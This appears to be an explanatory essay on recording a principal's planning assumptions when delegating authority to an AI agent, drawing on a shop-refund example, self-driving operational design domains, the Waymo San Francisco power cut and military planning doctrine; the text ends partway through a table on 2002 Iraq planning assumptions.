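# Recording a principal's planning assumptions when granting authority to an AI agent

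## What a planning assumption is and why limits do not replace it

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that carries out a task over many steps using tools such as email, databases and payment systems. People now give agents work that runs for days or weeks, along with authority to spend money, send messages or change records. The principal is the person or organisation that gives the agent this authority and on whose behalf it acts. A grant is the act of giving this authority, with a scope (what the agent may do) and a duration.

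Principals usually write down the task and its limits, but rarely the circumstances in which they expect the agent to work. Some of these circumstances are planning assumptions, meaning that the principal expects them to hold while the grant is in use and might have made a different grant without them. A principal who lists these assumptions and attaches the list to the grant has made an assumption record, which the agent or a human monitor can compare with events.

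### The refund case

Suppose a shop manager lets an AI agent approve refunds of up to $500 each while she is on leave for four weeks. The shop gets about 30 refund requests a week, and she expects that to continue. In the second week, a manufacturer recalls a product that the shop has sold in large numbers, and 400 requests arrive. The agent approves them all, which it has the authority to do because each is for less than $500.

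The manufacturer, however, reimburses shops only for recalled goods that customers send back through its own recall programme, so a shop that refunds customers directly loses the money. If the manager had been at her desk, she would have sent the customers to the manufacturer. She gave the agent no rule about recalled goods because she never imagined a recall. Refunds in the week she expected could have cost the shop at most $15,000 (30 refunds at the full $500), but under the same cap they could cost $200,000 in the week of the recall.

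The $500 cap is a limit, a rule on what the agent may do, and the agent obeyed it throughout. The planning assumption was that the requests would be ordinary returns, about 30 a week. The recall made this a violated premise, which is a planning assumption that turns out to be false, or becomes false, while the agent still holds its authority. The jump from 30 requests to 400 is an indicator, something observable that shows whether an assumption still holds. Planners at the research organisation RAND call indicators signposts. Dewar's *Assumption-Based Planning* gives the example of a dinner for two on a restaurant patio, planned on the assumption of fine weather. A morning forecast of evening rain tells the host that the assumption may fail while there is still time to book a table indoors.

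Strictly speaking, the agent acts on behalf of the shop, and the manager only assigns the work. Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, calls someone in the manager's role the delegator. The difference doesn't matter here because the manager decides for the shop.

### Sorting what a principal says

On her last afternoon, the manager might type: "Refund anyone with a receipt, keep it under $500, you'll get about 30 a week, mostly on Mondays." That sentence contains an instruction (refund anyone with a receipt), a limit ($500), a planning assumption (about 30 a week) and a forecast that changes nothing if it is wrong (mostly on Mondays). The agent can follow or disregard the instruction and the limit, but the other two are claims about the world that can only be true or false. The grammar doesn't distinguish the estimate that matters from the remark about Mondays, and an agent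 could mistake "about 30" for a quota and refuse the 31st customer, or dismiss it as small talk.

A belief is a planning assumption if the principal would have granted authority on different terms, or not at all, had they known it was false. Different terms might include a lower cap, a shorter duration, an exception, or a phone call before large batches. The manager would have typed the same message, minus its last three words, if she had known the requests would come on Thursdays, but she would not have typed it if she had known that 400 people would be returning a recalled product.

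*Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993), a RAND report for the US Army, defines an assumption as an assertion about the future that underlies an organisation's plans. It counts an assumption as important only if its negation would lead to significant changes in those plans. For example, the Army assumed that it would fight alongside the forces of other nations. It had spent heavily on preparing for this, but its operations would stay the same if it had to fight alone on some occasion, so the assumption fails the test. The Army also assumed that American long-range weapons would be effective, and without that the whole concept was in serious difficulty. The RAND team found 23 assumptions in the Army's documents, 15 stated and eight unstated. Of the examples printed in the report, the team judged in retrospect that only unstated ones were arguably important. This is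 one case from one organisation, but it is a reason not to treat the assumptions a principal has written down as the list of what the grant depends on.

Writing about AI oversight, Lumbroso (2026) reaches nearly the same criterion in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, proposing that whoever makes a significant choice in a delegation should also record what would have led them to choose differently. Most of Lumbroso's examples are choices that an agent makes and reports back, but granting authority is also a significant choice, and the principal has to supply the condition for it. Lumbroso notes that people asked for such a condition tend to write down what they would choose instead, or what they would lose by switching. Both are useful to know, but an agent can't tell from "I would have sent them to the manufacturer" when that would become the right choice.

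The test has some weaknesses. An assumption may be only slightly wrong, and the manager would not have changed anything for 35 requests a week. It can also be wrong in a harmless direction, as when only five people want refunds. The answer is the principal's guess about her own decision, which nobody can check by observation, and an anxious principal may answer yes to everything. Dewar, Builder and colleagues suggest that planners whose list is too long should count only larger changes as significant. This helps, but deciding what counts as significant still takes judgement.

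### Would a better limit have done the job?

One might object that the manager merely set the wrong limit. A ceiling of, say, $20,000 a week on all refunds together would probably have stopped the agent partway through the recall. A shop ought to have such a ceiling, because software can enforce it without any judgement and it limits the loss whatever the cause.

But to arrive at $20,000, the manager has to start from her assumption of 30 requests and add some slack, so the limit already includes the assumption but not the explanation. An agent that reaches the ceiling stops without knowing why. It would therefore also stop in a busy week after Christmas, and people with ordinary returns would wait for their money. The limit would also miss a small recall. If the product had sold badly and the recall had brought 20 extra requests, the refunds would not have reached any plausible ceiling,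 and the shop would still have forfeited the reimbursement on all 20.

The manager could have written the limit that fits this case exactly, "no direct refunds on recalled goods", only if she had thought of a recall. But she could have written her assumption, "ordinary returns, about 30 a week", without thinking of recalls, and 400 requests citing a safety notice would still have contradicted it. The main reason to record expectations as well as prohibitions is that a principal can describe the normal case far more easily than she can list the exceptions to it.

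### Why at the moment of the grant

The manager may find it hard to reconstruct her assumptions later, when something looks odd. Dewar, Builder and colleagues describe a similar difficulty in organisational planning. They advise looking for assumptions in a plan for the future rather than in current operations, partly because recent events may already have broken an assumption behind the operations, which makes it hard to get people to think about the old set at all. Dewar also describes how success lets an organisation's original assumptions become part of standard procedure, until nobody remembers making them.

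A planning assumption written down before the manager's leave began is also more credible than one she reports after the recall. If asked then what she had expected, she will say that she never meant to include recalled goods. She may be right, but the loss will have influenced her answer, and nobody can tell her expectation from her hindsight. Lumbroso argues more generally that when people give reasons after a decision, to an audience whose views they already know, those reasons tend to be shaped more by the wish for approval than by the truth.

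The most practical reason to record an assumption when granting authority is that the terms can still be changed. A manager who writes "ordinary returns" may wonder what an extraordinary return would be, and she can then add an exception or leave a colleague's number. After a loss, the same line can only help explain what happened.

A principal who records expectations while they are fresh will still leave some out. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) asked 73 experienced users to recall a time when an agent had failed their expectations. Only 36 described a specific failure of the kind under study, and the answers covered 14 of the 23 types in the researchers' taxonomy. When the participants read written scenarios instead, every type was familiar to at least some of them. The study concerns memories of past failures, so it is only indirect evidence of what people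 can say about their expectations, but it suggests that a blank box headed "assumptions" will elicit only a fraction of the assumptions a principal could recognise if prompted.

### False from the start, or false later

Suppose that the manufacturer had announced the recall the day before the manager left, in an email she had not opened. The assumption would then have been false when she made the grant, whereas in the original story it became false in the second week. A check before the agent starts can catch the unread email, but someone has to keep looking while the agent works to catch a later announcement. The clean-up also differs, because the unread email puts every refund since the first day in question, while the later announcement leaves the first week's refunds sound.

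American contract law makes a similar distinction. If both parties were mistaken about a basic assumption when they made the contract, the party harmed by the mistake may be able to void the contract. If a later event defeats the assumption, the law may instead excuse further performance. Neither rule helps a party who had taken on the risk.

### Unforeseen is not the same as untrained

A violated premise is a different problem from the one machine-learning researchers have long worried about, in which a system behaves unreliably because a situation is unlike its training data. The refund agent may have read about many recalls in training and may know the usual reimbursement rules better than the manager does, but she did not anticipate a recall when she granted it authority. Conversely, the manager might order a switch to a payment form that no model has ever seen. The agent's competence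 would then be in doubt, but its authority would not, because she expected the change. More training helps with the payment form, but it helps with the recall only if the agent also knows, or correctly guesses, what the manager was assuming.

Mittal and colleagues make a related distinction in their taxonomy, which they built from 163,487 Reddit posts about AI agents. They exclude pure limits of capability and count only conduct that departs from what the user expected. Their category "environment adaptation failure" covers agents that keep to a plan after events have invalidated it, and accounts for 35 of the 6,623 failures they identified (0.5%). The posts come largely from programmers, and the researchers say that Reddit reports do not measure how often failures occur. Someone must also notice a failure before posting about it, which is hard when every action was within the rules. Still,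 the figure does not support the claim that violated premises are a common complaint today.

### What current proposals record

Several groups have recently proposed what a grant to an AI agent should contain. The broadest proposal is *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), from Google DeepMind, which treats delegation as a series of decisions that transfer authority and accountability along with a task. The delegator splits the task until someone can verify each piece, finds an agent for each, and settles the terms in a contract that states how the parties will verify the result. The specification must define at least the roles, the resource boundaries, how often the agent reports, and the certificates it needs to qualify. The paper also sketches additions to existing agent protocols, including a field for the evidence an agent must return and access tokens that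 grant, for instance, read-only access to a single folder.

Under their framework, contracts should allow renegotiation after unforeseen external events. The framework lists external triggers for revising a delegation: the delegator changes or cancels the task, an outside resource fails or becomes more expensive, more urgent work arrives, or a security system flags a harmful action. A product recall doesn't clearly fit any of these. Agents should also step outside what organisation theorists call the zone of indifference, the range of instructions that a subordinate carries out without reflection, whenever a permitted request looks ambiguous in its context. The refund agent needed that habit, but the 200th request looks much like the first unless the agent knows that the manager expected 30, and none of the example fields has a place for that number.

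Other proposals leave the same gap. *Minimal Oversight* (2026) defines a delegation by its principal, its agent, the set of authorised tasks and a corrector who reviews the outputs, and it ties autonomy to the agent's success rate before correction. A corrector who judged refunds by the written rules would score all 400 as successes. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (2026), a review of research on AI assistants, finds that controls on authority deal with three questions: which principal the assistant represents, whether an approval is valid, and whether the action is within scope. *Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems*, a draft by Bucci, Caballero and Karp for the Decentralized Identity Foundation, an industry standards group, comes closest to diagnosing the gap. They point out that credentials encode what an agent may do but not why,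 so authority can outlive the conditions that justified it. However, the new signal they ask for is whether the person who granted the authority can still redirect or revoke it, which would cover the manager's ability to step in from her beach but not the refund requests themselves.

Armesto and Kolb (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intent*, come closest to having room for assumptions. They define a delegation envelope as the region of actions that an institution has authorised in advance. From a loosely worded request the system derives four "contracts", on the meaning of the task, the admissible evidence, the permitted method and the institutional authority. Each supplies a test, and the envelope $D$ is the set of available actions $a \in A$ that pass all four:

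$$D = \{\, a \in A : \sigma(a) \land \epsilon(a) \land \pi(a) \land \iota(a) \,\}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the test of meaning, $\epsilon$ of evidence, $\pi$ of method and $\iota$ of authority. The agent acts alone inside the envelope, asks at its edge, and must escalate or abstain outside it. In the worked example, an agent rebooks a business trip. It may act alone if the flight is domestic, the cabin is the same and the fare rises by no more than $200, and it must use airline data less than 15 minutes old. A refund of $180 to a customer with a valid receipt passes the corresponding four tests both before and during the recall.

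Armesto and Kolb also observe that individually authorised steps can be prohibited in combination, and they add a constraint on whole sequences of actions that can cover cumulative risk. This could catch 400 refunds if somebody has set a limit on the number. Their conditions can describe the world as well as the action. For example, the travel agent must escalate if there is a visa risk, and a manager could add "no open recall" as a condition if she had thought of it. They list assumptions among the materials used to make the contracts, but their sample record has no field for them. They say such a record is valuable because it makes unresolved fields visible, but an expectation without its own field can be missing without leaving a visible blank.

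## Listing the operating conditions, as is done for self-driving cars

Manufacturers of self-driving cars already record the circumstances that the proposals for AI agents leave out. Most automated driving systems work only on certain roads, in certain weather and up to certain speeds. Engineers call these conditions the system's operational design domain. SAE International, an engineering association, defines the term in its standard J3016 as the operating conditions under which a driving automation system is "specifically designed to function". These include restrictions of place, weather and time of day, and any road or traffic features that must be present or absent. For instance, a system might be designed only for four-lane divided motorways in dry weather.

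### How engineers write a condition

The international standard ISO 34503 (ISO, 2023) sorts operating conditions into scenery, environmental conditions and dynamic elements. Scenery covers whatever stays in place, such as road types, junctions and lane widths, and includes traffic lights even though they change. Environmental conditions are weather, airborne particles, lighting and data connectivity. Dynamic elements are the other road users and the car itself. The standard divides each group further, for example splitting weather into temperature, wind, rainfall and snowfall.

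The three groups come from an earlier British specification by Khastgir (2020), *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)*. Under one of its rules, anyone who names a broad category is responsible for everything within it, so a manufacturer who claims that its car can handle junctions has also claimed that it can handle roundabouts. This rule would also suit a grant of authority to an agent. Under it, a shop manager who authorises refunds for "returns" has included returns of recalled goods, whether or not she thought of them.

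People can disagree about what "heavy rain" means, so engineers define such terms with numbers. ASAM, an association of car makers and their suppliers, has drafted a computer-readable language for operating conditions. In one of its examples, rain counts as heavy if more than 5 mm falls per hour and the drops are over 1 mm across. Conditions can also depend on one another. For example, a car with a top speed of 80 km/h may have to stay below 40 km/h in heavy fog. The description must place every situation either inside or outside the domain.

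This precision lets people compare two lists before a car drives. In another ASAM example, a city's list of expected conditions includes dense traffic, fog and snow, and rules out only lorries. The car's domain includes traffic only up to medium density and excludes cyclists, fog and snow. The car therefore can't drive itself in this city, partly because the city's list doesn't rule out cyclists. Precise boundaries also matter because, as ISO acknowledges, a domain will never cover everything a car may meet. ISO concludes that the boundary must be objective and that the car needs a safe response when it crosses it.

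### Permissive and restrictive lists

Whoever writes a list of operating conditions has to decide whether a self-driving car may drive in conditions that aren't listed. A permissive list allows this, so a car with a blank list could drive anywhere. A restrictive list doesn't, so a car with a blank list couldn't drive at all.

ASAM recommends restrictive lists as the default, though individual entries can still make exceptions. It argues that the world contains things no taxonomy has named, and that engineers are unlikely to have designed a car for a feature they did not foresee. A permissive list leaves it unclear whether the car may deal with such a feature. ASAM accepts that permissive lists are convenient for very broad domains, but it advises stating numerical ranges in both kinds of list. A permissive list that omits lane width, for example, implies that an ordinary car can drive down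 a lane 1.5 metres wide.

Under a permissive rule such as "Approve all refunds except on gift cards and sale items", the refund agent would approve a refund for the recalled product. A restrictive rule such as "Approve refunds for items that did not suit, did not fit or arrived damaged" would not cover a customer who quotes a safety notice.

However, the restrictive version also excludes a customer who was sent the same jacket twice, and someone has to handle her request. The manager could reasonably mix the two versions. An unfamiliar reason for a return, or an unfamiliar rule about who pays, can change the economics of a refund, so the manager should use the restrictive version for those. She doesn't need to list the languages customers may write in. Even the restrictive entries depend on what customers mention, so someone who writes only "it arrived damaged" about a recalled product will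 pass.

### What happens at the boundary

Under Khastgir's specification, an automated driving system must monitor itself and the listed conditions while it drives, although a safety operator may watch the conditions during trials. If the conditions are about to stop being met, the system can switch to a reduced mode, such as driving more slowly. If the car has a human driver who must be ready to step in, the system can issue a take-over request. It can also bring the car to a minimal risk condition, a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash when the trip can't continue.

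A manufacturer must therefore show that the car drives well within the domain and, as Hawkins explains in *Defining the operating environment*, that it detects when the conditions no longer hold and then reaches a safe state or hands control to a person.

Actions that were safe when taken can cause trouble after conditions change. *Safety Implications of transitioning through ODDs*, from the German research institute Fraunhofer, describes a car following another on a motorway when rain begins. The gap that was long enough on a dry road may be too short on a wet one, and the car needs time to widen it. The researchers calculate how much braking capacity the car must have in the meantime and how quickly it must be safe again, and use these thresholds to decide whether it may continue or must stop.

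The refund agent has a similar problem when it learns of the recall, because it may have approved refunds that morning that the bank has not yet paid. It should hold those as well as the new requests. In a reduced mode, the agent would stop refunds on the recalled product, tell those customers to expect a delay, and continue with ordinary returns. This is usually better than stopping all refunds, since the recall doesn't affect a customer who is returning shoes in the wrong size.

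### Testing the assumptions in service

Some assumptions can fail without any single car detecting it. A manufacturer's safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a car is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. UL 4600 (UL, 2023), a standard for autonomous products, requires manufacturers to keep testing this argument with safety performance indicators.

*A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (Koopman and Kane, 2021) defines a safety performance indicator as a measured quantity with a threshold, tied to a claim in the safety case. If a camera misses 1% of objects, that figure is only a measurement until someone decides how many misses are acceptable, given the car's other sensors. Ride smoothness is also worth measuring, but it isn't a safety performance indicator if no safety claim depends on it. When an indicator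 crosses its threshold, the claim is false and the manufacturer has to repair its safety argument. Someone may have overlooked a reason the claim could fail, or made an assumption that was less true than they thought.

Crossing the threshold does not necessarily stop a car, and one car's data is often not enough to detect the problem. If the safety case allows one incident of a certain type per 100 million kilometres, a single incident proves little, and the manufacturer has to check the whole fleet's record to see whether there are too many. In June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems. According to UN News (2026), it requires manufacturers to monitor and report performance continuously after deployment.

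In the shop example, the distinction is between measuring how well the agent works and testing what the manager believed. The average time to approve a refund measures performance, and it might have looked excellent in the week of the recall. The share of requests that concern a single product tests her belief that the requests are ordinary returns. In a chain of 50 shops, each branch might see only three extra requests for a recalled kettle and not suspect a problem, while head office would see 150.

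### Waymo and the San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo, which runs a driverless taxi service in the city, had planned for dark traffic lights, which its cars treat as four-way stops. In some cases, though, a car requests confirmation from a remote assistant that it is safe to cross, and waits for an answer. Waymo (2026) wrote in a filing with the California Public Utilities Commission that this "usually happens promptly".

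Some lights failed as early as noon, but the cars had no notable problems for several hours. At about 5 pm, confirmation requests rose well above their usual level. The remote assistants took longer to respond, and some cars waited for them at dark junctions, which added to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm.

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in the category that California's regulator reserves for cars that can't proceed without outside help. In over 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. In the rest, people had to retrieve it. The total includes stops caused by heavy traffic and other drivers, so it overstates how many were caused by dark traffic signals. The fleet also crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But SFCTA, the county's transportation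 authority, reports that at least three cars hindered emergency services and that one ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes.

The failed assumption was that a remote assistant would answer soon after a car asked. Three days after the power cut, Waymo wrote in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that it had introduced the confirmation checks out of caution when its service was new, that they had worked well in smaller outages, and that it was now adapting them to its present scale. This suggests that the assumption had become less reliable as the fleet grew, and that nobody found out until a large outage tested it.

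Simple arithmetic shows why size matters. If $r$ requests arrive per minute, each takes $h$ minutes to answer, and $c$ assistants are on duty, they can keep up only while

$$r \times h \le c$$

When one traffic light breaks down, $r$ barely changes. A power cut puts much of the fleet in front of dark traffic lights at the same time, but $c$ stays the same. Waymo has about 70 remote assistants in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines, according to The Voice of San Francisco. At a city hearing in March 2026, the company declined to disclose the ratio of remote operators to cars. City dispatchers called Waymo's telephone line for emergency services 31 times, and KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that one wait lasted 53 minutes.

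Koopman, a professor emeritus at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that he saw an "operational management failure" rather than a failure of the cars' software. The cars could handle a dark traffic light, so they had not left their domain in that respect. Khastgir's specification excludes the human driver or dispatcher from the domain, and ISO's list has a heading for connectivity but none for how long a person takes to answer. A manufacturer could therefore fill in every line without recording that it relied on prompt replies.

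Some robotaxis also blocked others, so freeing one could mean moving another first, according to Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre. The centre argues that this is difficult for a company whose approach treats each car as independent.

Waymo has since added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dead traffic lights, and a way to mark a region as blacked out so that cars there send fewer requests. In *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, Wang (2026) quotes a Waymo director as saying that cars no longer need to contact remote assistance at dead lights during a regional outage. The alert shows when the assumption is failing, and the regional marking makes the cars less dependent on it.

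However, an alert on requests could have gained Waymo less than an hour, because requests surged at about 5 pm and the company suspended the service 55 minutes later. An alert on the number of dark traffic lights in the service area might have come much earlier, since the first lights failed around noon. That number is a less exact indicator, because the cars managed well for most of the afternoon, but the earlier alert would have given Waymo time to bring in more assistants or reduce the fleet.

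### A checklist for an agent's grant

The approach isn't confined to roads. Fraunhofer's *Autonomous Systems on a Leash* extends the definition of an operational design domain to any AI system, and recommends describing the operating environment explicitly because an open environment brings more unexpected situations. Its examples are machines such as trains and mobile robots. An agent that works with emails and payments needs different headings, and six seem useful for most grants:

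- **Volume:** how many cases the principal expects, how large they are and how they are spread.
- **Counterparties:** who will be dealing with the agent, and in what capacity.
- **Data sources:** which records the agent relies on, and how current and complete they are.
- **Rules in force:** the laws, contracts and policies that the principal has in mind.
- **Who is reachable:** who can answer the agent's questions, how fast and how many.
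- **Other agents at work:** which other automated systems deal with the same people, money or records.

The shop manager might fill them in as follows. The numbers are her guesses at the point where she would want to hear about a change.

| Group | What the manager expects | In the week of the recall |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | At most 60 requests a week, and at most 8 for any one product | Fails: 400 requests, most of them for one product |
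| Counterparties | Customers who bought the item from this shop and are asking for themselves | Holds |
| Data sources | Sales records less than a day old, showing purchases and earlier refunds | Holds |
| Rules in force | Only the shop's own returns policy decides how a refund works | Fails: the manufacturer's recall programme now matters |
| Who is reachable | A colleague who answers within four hours and can take 10 questions a day | Fails if the agent refers each request separately |
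| Other agents at work | A chatbot that answers questions about deliveries and never offers refunds | Unknown until someone checks what it tells customers about the recall |

The two volume limits serve different purposes. If the 400 requests arrive evenly over seven days, the weekly total passes 60 on the second day, when the agent may already have paid out $30,000. The limit of eight for a single product is reached on the first day, after payouts of no more than $4,000. The single-product limit would also catch the small recall with 20 extra requests, but it would occasionally raise a false alarm, for example when a popular jacket turns out to run small.

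The Waymo case shows why a principal should include the line about the colleague. A manager who writes "If in doubt, ask Sam" is assuming that doubts will be rare. If Sam needs five minutes for each of 400 requests, he has 33 hours of work, and at 10 requests a day he would finish after the manager's return. The agent should instead ask him one question about the whole batch and hold those refunds until he replies.

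Other agents should have their own line in the list because two systems can cause damage together even when each stays within its limits. If the chatbot reads about the recall and sends every worried customer to the refund form, the refund agent then approves the resulting surge of requests.

A manager about to go on leave won't write pages of this, and long lists have other drawbacks. Hawkins suggests starting with a coarse description of the environment and adding detail only where it turns out to affect the vehicle. For the shop, that might mean one line for each group, with a number only where a different number would have led the manager to change the grant.

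### Where the comparison with cars breaks down

An operational design domain describes what a machine can handle, so engineers can test whether a car brakes safely on a wet road and widen its domain if it does. But testing an agent cannot show whether the manager wanted it to refund recalled goods, because a planning assumption describes what the principal had in mind.

Another ISO concept, the target operational domain, comes closer. It means the conditions in which people expect a system to operate. A city buying a shuttle service could describe its streets this way, but the description would be a requirement for the vehicle to meet. The city would welcome a shuttle that could also handle conditions it had not expected, whereas the manager would not welcome an agent that could process recall refunds even faster.

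The list of attributes is also far more settled for roads than for office work. Hawkins reports that one American taxonomy drew on more than 50 sources, and that the published lists overlap substantially, although none is guaranteed to be complete. A manufacturer that overlooks fog, for example, will find it in any of them. The six groups for agents have no such history. A legal department or a hospital would probably need others, and some premises won't fit under any heading.

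Finally, a car carries sensors for many of the conditions on its list, while an office agent sees only the accounts and messages someone has given it access to. The agent can't check even a clear condition, such as "No recall is in force", if the manufacturer's notices go to an inbox it isn't allowed to read.

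## Stating the purpose and testing each assumption, as military planners do

Military planning is closer to the shop manager's problem than car engineering is. A commander also gives someone a task and the authority to carry it out, expects certain circumstances, and may be out of contact when those circumstances change. To prepare for this, planners write down their assumptions and try to find out whether they are true, and commanders explain the purpose of an operation so that subordinates can improvise when the plan no longer fits.

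### Separating facts from assumptions

The US armed services plan joint operations using the manual *Joint Planning* (JP 5-0, current edition July 2025). The Army's own manuals, ADP 5-0 and FM 5-0, follow much the same method. In the course described in Air Command and Staff College's *Joint Campaigning JC5520 Syllabus* (2026), officers practise planning on an invented crisis in the South China Sea. They analyse the mission, develop several courses of action, test them in war games, choose one and write the order.

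Planners sort facts from assumptions while they analyse the mission. Small Wars Journal's *Facts and Assumptions at the Theater Strategic and Operational Levels of War*, a primer for planning staffs, advises them to write facts in the present tense and to leave out any that the commander already knows. One of its example facts is that the United States has an agreement with a certain country on the legal status of American troops there. A statement that the agreement will still be in force next spring would be an assumption. The primer quotes an earlier edition of JP 5-0, which defines an assumption as a supposition about the present or the future that planners presume true "in the absence of facts".

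An assumption can therefore concern the present. If the manager hasn't looked, "No product we sell is under recall today" is an assumption, and she can settle it by reading her email. Her email can't settle whether any product will be recalled in the next four weeks, so "No product we sell will be recalled in the next four weeks" remains an assumption even after she reads it.

To stay in the plan, an assumption must be "logical, realistic, and essential for planning to continue". It is logical if it fits what the planners already know, and realistic if it is likely to be true. Under joint doctrine, planners should not assume away an enemy's capabilities just because the plan would be easier without them. An assumption is essential if the planners can't continue without it. Army manuals have traditionally expressed the same idea as two tests: an assumption must be valid (likely to be true)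 and necessary.

Suppose the manager assumes that every customer who sends a receipt is honest. This isn't realistic with about 120 requests in four weeks, so she should drop the assumption and tell the agent to match receipts against sales records. The assumption that the card processor will stay online is realistic but not essential, because if it fails, the refunds only go out late.

These tests cover how likely an assumption is to be true, but not how much damage would follow if it were false. "No recalls" passes easily because most months bring none, yet the manager's plan fails if there is one. Testing whether an assumption is "essential" is also less useful to her than to a military staff. A staff that doesn't know where its ships can unload has to stop and think, whereas she can type a grant in a minute without settling anything. A better test for her is whether she would have changed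 the grant had she known the assumption was false.

### From an assumption to a branch plan

Once an assumption has passed, planners try to find out whether it is true so that they no longer have to assume it. For example, a division due to attack on day 40 might plan on a neighbouring country letting it unload its tanks at a port near the border. This assumption is realistic because the country has allowed it before, and necessary because the plan cannot work without a port.

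The staff writes the assumption down and turns it into a question, "Will the government open the port to our ships?" Planners call such a question an information requirement. A commander keeps a short list of critical ones, whose answers would force a decision, and assigns someone to answer each. For the port question, that might be the military attaché at the embassy.

The question also needs a deadline, which depends on how long the alternative takes. If the port is closed, the ships need 12 days to reach another one, and the tanks need 10 more to drive up from there. The commander must therefore know by day 18. Even an accurate answer on day 25 would come too late for the division to attack on time.

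If the government says yes, the assumption becomes a fact and the staff can stop asking. If it says no, the commander turns to a branch plan, an alternative the staff has prepared for this case, which uses the other port, another road and perhaps a smaller attack. If day 18 arrives without an answer, the commander has to choose between trusting the assumption and starting the branch, and knows to make that choice because the assumption was written down.

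Planners can also make an assumption more likely to be true. According to a summary of the 2017 JP 5-0 (NDU Press, 2017), plans for a possible crisis are branches of a wider campaign plan, and the campaign should address their assumptions to reduce uncertainty. In the example, diplomats might negotiate access to the port years before anyone needs it. The manager could similarly ask her largest suppliers to send safety notices to an inbox the agent can read.

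Her deadlines are much shorter than the division's. If the bank pays out approved refunds overnight, the agent has until the evening to discover that an assumption has failed. But the branch takes only seconds to start, because the agent only has to hold the payments.

### Commander's intent

Commander's intent is a short statement of an operation's purpose and desired end state, meant to guide subordinates when the plan no longer fits. The Army's version may also name key tasks, which the force must do whichever course of action it follows. In joint doctrine, the intent also states where the commander will and will not accept risk.

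For example, a military company's task might be to hold a bridge until noon on Tuesday so that supply trucks can cross the river. If a flood sweeps the bridge away on Monday, the company can't carry out the task, but a captain who knows about the trucks can look for another crossing. Commanders often weaken their statements of purpose by specifying where each unit should go and what it should destroy. These details repeat the plan, so they stop being useful if the plan fails.

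Gary Klein, a psychologist who studies how experienced people make decisions under pressure, proposed a script for intent statements in the 1990s. It has seven slots:

- the purpose of the task, meaning the larger goal behind it
- the objective, as a picture of the desired outcome
- the sequence of steps in the plan
- the reason for choosing this plan
- key decisions that may come up
- antigoals, or outcomes to avoid
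- constraints and other considerations

A commander need not fill every slot each time. Antigoals are especially useful for an agent, because a principal's description of success may not rule out every unacceptable way of reaching it. Assumptions tend to appear in the slot for reasons, where they are easy to overlook. For example, "We are taking the north road because the south road floods" assumes that the south road floods, which somebody could check.

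An intent statement can't replace a list of assumptions, because subordinates have to know when to use it. Shattuck points out in *Communicating Intent and Imparting Presence* that they need the intent only once the battle departs from what the commander imagined. By then, the circumstances in which the commander wrote it have changed too.

If the manager had told the agent only her purpose, that customers should get their money quickly and come back to the shop, approving 400 refunds in a week would have looked like a success. If she had recorded only her assumption that about 30 requests would arrive each week, the agent could have noticed that something was wrong but would have had no guidance on what to do next. It might have frozen every refund for the rest of her leave. With both the purpose and the assumption, it can recognise that her plan no longer fits the situation and look for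 a response she would accept.

### How often subordinates act as intended

Intent statements don't guarantee that subordinates will do what their commander would have wanted. In a simulation reported in Shattuck and Woods's *Communication Of Intent In Military Command and Control Systems*, company commanders matched their superior's intent only 34% of the time.

The commanders of four active-duty battalions each received a brigade order to defend a sector and prepare to counterattack, and had a week to write a battalion order with a statement of intent. Four company commanders in each battalion then had a week to write their own orders, which they briefed back to the battalion commander. They believed the exercise was practice in writing orders.

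An investigator read all the orders and wrote two surprise situation reports for each battalion. In one, something blocked the companies from carrying out their mission, but they could still achieve the battalion commander's larger aims. In the other, the companies had finished their mission with little trouble and had to decide what to do next. The intent statements contained enough information for a good response to both. Each battalion commander predicted what the company commanders should do, and later judged their answers against this prediction.

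Sixteen company commanders had two reports each, for a total of 32 episodes. The battalion commanders counted 17 answers (53%) as matches. In three of these, the company commander had misread the information and reached the expected decision by coincidence. In three others, the decision differed substantially, but the battalion commander accepted it because the subordinate was "thinking along the right lines". Without these six, 11 matches (34%) remain.

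The better figure depends on what one wants to know. The stricter count may be too harsh in the three episodes where the superior was satisfied with a different decision, since the superior may have been right to be satisfied. There is less reason to count the coincidences as successes, because nobody can rely on a misreading to produce the right decision again.

The company commanders who succeeded began by working out where friendly and enemy forces were. They referred to the intent statement and the procedures in the order, and they recognised that they had to coordinate with neighbouring units before acting. Those who failed generally didn't refer to the intent statement. One wanted to move his unit when there was no time, and the enemy would have caught it on the flank. Some wouldn't act without more information, and some ignored reports they had received about the enemy. Others stuck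 to their assigned mission after a major event nearby put the battalion's larger goals at risk. In some cases the two commanders disagreed about the meaning of a doctrinal term such as "delay".

Some company commanders had worked for their superior for a week and others for up to 21 months, but longer service did not visibly lead to better matches. With only 16 people, though, the study could easily have missed a modest effect.

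The study also involved only four battalion commanders, and their subordinates may have taken less care over what looked like a paperwork exercise than they would in battle. Every company commander received an intent statement, so the results can't show how much the statements helped. Still, the mismatches appeared even though the company commanders had briefed their plans back beforehand. Subordinates who can repeat the plan correctly may still differ from their commander on what to do without it.

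### The 2002 plans for Iraq

Written assumptions can prove wrong without anyone acting on it, as happened with the American invasion of Iraq. Battle and Blanton (2007), in *Top Secret Polo Step*, published briefing slides that US Central Command, the military headquarters responsible for the Middle East, had prepared in 2002. A slide from August of that year is headed "Key Planning Assumptions". Here is how three of its entries compare with what happened.

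| Assumption in August 2002 | What happened |
|---|---|
| The State Department will promote a broad-based, credible provisional government before the invasion | Failed: no such government existed when the invasion began on 20 March 2003, and an American-led authority ran the country until June 2004 |
| Iraqi troops will stay in their garrisons and not fight US forces | Largely failed: some units fought, many soldiers went home, and the occupation authority dissolved the army in May 2003 |
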